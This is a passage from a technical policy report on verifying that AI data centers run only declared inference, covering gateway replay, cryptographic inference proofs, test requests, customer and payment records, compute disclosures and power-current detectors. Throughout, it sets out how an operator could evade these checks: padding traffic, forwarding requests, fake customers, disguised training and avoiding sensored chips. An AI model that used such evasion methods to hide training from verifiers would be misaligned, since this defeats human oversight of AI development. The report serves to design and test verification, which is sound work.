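Replay could also miss saved answers that an operator reuses for its own requests, because the declared model originally produced them. If the operator rotated through 50 million saved answers, which the site could generate in under two minutes, a sample of 3,200 would contain a repeat only about 10% of the time (own calculation). A verifier could make reusing answers much harder by contributing to each seed after the request arrives, since an old answer would then probably not match.

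### What the gateway device leaves open

Nobody has yet built the complete device. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But their simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second, while the 100,000-GPU site could send 320 gigabits per second. They also want security specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it. David (in Somerville) judges that the technical tools for verification in general are not ready to deploy.

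The design also assumes that the site has no other way to communicate. An operator that controls the building might send data by radio, over the power lines or even through heat. Someone therefore has to monitor the site physically, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

The device does not directly prevent hidden computing, which is its most important limitation for a claim that no training occurs. A training run that stays inside the site adds no false records for the verifier to sample, so no number of successful replays would reveal it.

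*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests going further, for example by wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before the operator could finish uploading them to inference servers. It also suggests recomputing answers so precisely that the capacity for hidden messages falls below 0.01%, too little to send out rollouts for reinforcement learning. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around such measures, unless AI greatly speeds up their research.

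### Cryptographic proof of inference

Replay requires a facility that both sides accept. A cryptographic proof would let the verifier check an answer without running the model or seeing its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. It can then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

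The main obstacle has been the amount of computation these proofs require. In early 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs of this type as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic has reduced this to 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time for Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model with 400 billion weights. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. The only previous attempt with this model took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, so the new system is more than 5,000 times faster (own calculation, ignoring differences in hardware).

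Proving every answer would still take far too much compute. Proving just 1% of them would take 70% to 95% as much GPU time as generating all of them. The proofs are also large. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB, roughly 90 times the size of a streamed answer of that length (own calculation).

Sampling makes the computation manageable. If the verifier picked 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could prove them in a little over eight hours. An ordinary processor could check the proofs in 15 hours, at about 17 seconds each (own calculation).

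A proof shows which model produced an answer, but not where the model ran. If the inspected site forwards a request to another site, the other site can supply a valid proof. A proof also doesn't show whether the customer works for the operator or what the site's other chips are doing.

### Test requests from the verifier

A verifier can also open an account and send requests like any other customer. It can use these requests with the gateway device to test whether the operator's records are complete. The verifier knows what it sent, when it sent it and what came back. If the operator says that a particular site received a request, one of that site's hashes should cover it, and the verifier can ask the operator to open that record. If no hash covers the request, it went to another site or bypassed the device.

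The detection formula applies here too. If the operator secretly answers 10% of requests with a smaller model, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 31 test requests will get the smaller model (own calculation). This works only if the operator can't recognize the verifier. The verifier's accounts should have ordinary payment details, locations and prompts, and the verifier might ask real companies to send some requests on its behalf. Going through a reseller would hide the verifier better, but some resellers substitute models themselves, so the operator might not be to blame for a wrong answer.

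Test requests show that the service is real for the people who send them. They provide little evidence about the rest of the traffic, because an operator could answer a few hundred outside requests honestly and generate everything else itself.

### Payment and customer records

To find out whether other customers are real, a verifier can start with the largest. For the Alibaba model mentioned earlier, contacting 29 clients would cover 90% of the requests. Each could show its invoices and compare the number of tokens it received with the number in the operator's log. The verifier could then ask banks to confirm the payments and look for links between each customer and the operator.

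If a large client is a reseller, its records identify only the next layer of customers. For a chatbot with millions of individual subscribers, the verifier could contact a random sample, but many real people would ignore a message from an inspector, so a missing reply would be only weak evidence that a subscriber is fake.

These records are most useful against a private company acting alone. A state that controls the banks could set up companies just to send requests, and produce consistent records for them. There seems to be no published trial of test requests or customer records as checks on a data center's workload.

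### Disclosures of how a company uses its chips

Customer records account for only part of a company's computing. The disclosures Lifland proposes would cover all of it, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce them. The company would log the GPU-hours, GPU type and time of every job, and assign each job to one of four categories.

| Category | User in the log | Other information in the log |
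|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code, data sets, and links to the jobs and agents that it started or that started it |
| External inference | Customer's API key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company may keep it, and whether the result feeds into training |
| Internal inference | API key | The same as for external inference, and links to any AI research jobs it launched |
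| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company may keep the input, and links to the jobs it monitors |

The company would then separate jobs that improve AI capabilities from those that do not, and estimate how much of its computing was idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would check them.

In Dean and Larsen's illustrative example, a company uses 19% of its computing to serve customers and 64% for capabilities research. Safeguard classifiers and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company uses the results to improve its models. If this company ran a single site and claimed that it mainly served the public, the heavy customer traffic would be genuine but the claim would be false.

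Dean and Larsen want companies to shift computing away from capabilities research. In their second example, customer service takes 51% of computing. External traffic could help check such a shift even if the verifier didn't know the number of bytes per token. If nothing else about the service changed, egress should rise about 2.7-fold, for example from 7.6 to 20 GB per second for 100,000 GPUs that stream one token per record (own calculation). The operator could produce the same increase by putting fewer tokens in each record or adding padding, so the verifier would also have to confirm that the format stayed the same.

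The logs have gaps that a fake customer could use. An API key shows which account sent a request, but not whether the account's owner is independent of the company. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no transcripts, so the logs contain only token counts for them. A company that wanted to hide its own research could give its fake customers the same terms.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak when there is serious pressure to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would be 6,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 operations in nine days at the rate Heim and colleagues estimate (own calculation). *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more skeptical of broad totals and predicts that checking only figures such as the split between training and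 inference will not be enough.

### Electrical current as a second signal

The current that flows into a GPU can reveal work that does not appear in the network traffic or the company's logs. Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The recordings covered declared work (generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle), undisguised training, and training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. The GPU alternated between training and inference in one disguise and ran both at once in another. Two others, jitter and padding, disturbed the regular timing of the training steps, and the fifth lowered the GPU's power limit.

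The detection rate was at least 99.9% for all five disguises, even though the detector had learned only from declared work. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a day of recordings with 188 training episodes, some only five seconds long, hidden among ordinary inference. The detector caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds.

These results depend on a good reference recording of declared work. When Kimpson left all idle periods out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which an inspector would notice quickly. Secret training during the recording is more dangerous because it can blind the detector without raising an alarm. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings the detector learned from, the detector completely missed a separate fine-tuning run.

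Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with known training. The detector can pass such tests and still miss disguised training. In one case, it caught more than 99.6% of open training even after corrupt recordings had left it unable to detect a disguised run. References also need recordings from several days, because one based on about four minutes of work on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

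An alarm shows only that the GPU did something its operator had not declared. The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

Measuring the chips' current complements measuring traffic because the two methods miss different things. An operator can send 40 GB of padding per second while its chips train, but the padding doesn't make their current look like inference. A verifier might not need a sensor on every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site were secretly training, a random sample of 63 chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Sensors on those 63 chips would also produce only about seven false alarms an hour, instead of the 11,000 estimated earlier for the whole site (own calculation). But the operator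 could avoid training on the chips with sensors, so the verifier would have to hide the sensors or move them without warning.

The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and Kimpson left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. It is still unknown whether the method works on thousands of chips that serve many models at once.

### Matching the checks to the deceptions

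The table compares these checks with the four deceptions described earlier. It assumes that each check works as intended and that the operator trains models on the chips it frees.

| Check | Meaningless data | Requests from the operator itself | Real requests answered elsewhere | Research disguised as customer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway records and replay | Catches it | Confirms the answers, but not who asked | Catches it if the device covers every link and the verifier also samples the forwarded traffic | Misses it |
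| Cryptographic proof | Catches it, because padding has no valid proof | Confirms the model, but not who asked | Misses it | Misses it |
| Test requests | Catch padding only if it surrounds the verifier's own answers | Miss them | Catch it if the site has no matching record or a delay gives it away | Miss it |
| Payment and customer records | May show that the recipients are not customers | May catch them | Miss it, because the customers are real | May reveal links to the operator |
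| Compute disclosures | Catch it if auditors can see every job | May catch them if auditors can identify the users | Catch it if auditors can see what the site's chips are doing | May catch it if auditors can trace how the company uses the answers |
| Supply current | Catches the training behind it | Misses them, but catches training on other chips | Catches the training behind it | Misses it |

Replay forces the operator to do the inference that its traffic implies, and measuring supply current can reveal training on the remaining chips. Together they could support a claim that a site does no training, even if every customer were fake. They cannot show that the site serves the public, because that requires evidence about the users.

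Disguised research gets past every technical check in the table, so only the customer records and the disclosures can address it.

Most of the technical checks aim to establish that a site runs only permitted inference. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into this approach, though she does not consider it useless. She contrasts it with training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui says training verification is arguably more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

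Inference-only checks fit a complete pause on training at the monitored sites much better than they fit a cap. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, a company could legally fine-tune a small model for a hospital at the same site that serves its customers. A detector that flags all training as a violation would flag this run, and the verifier would still need another way to measure the run's size.
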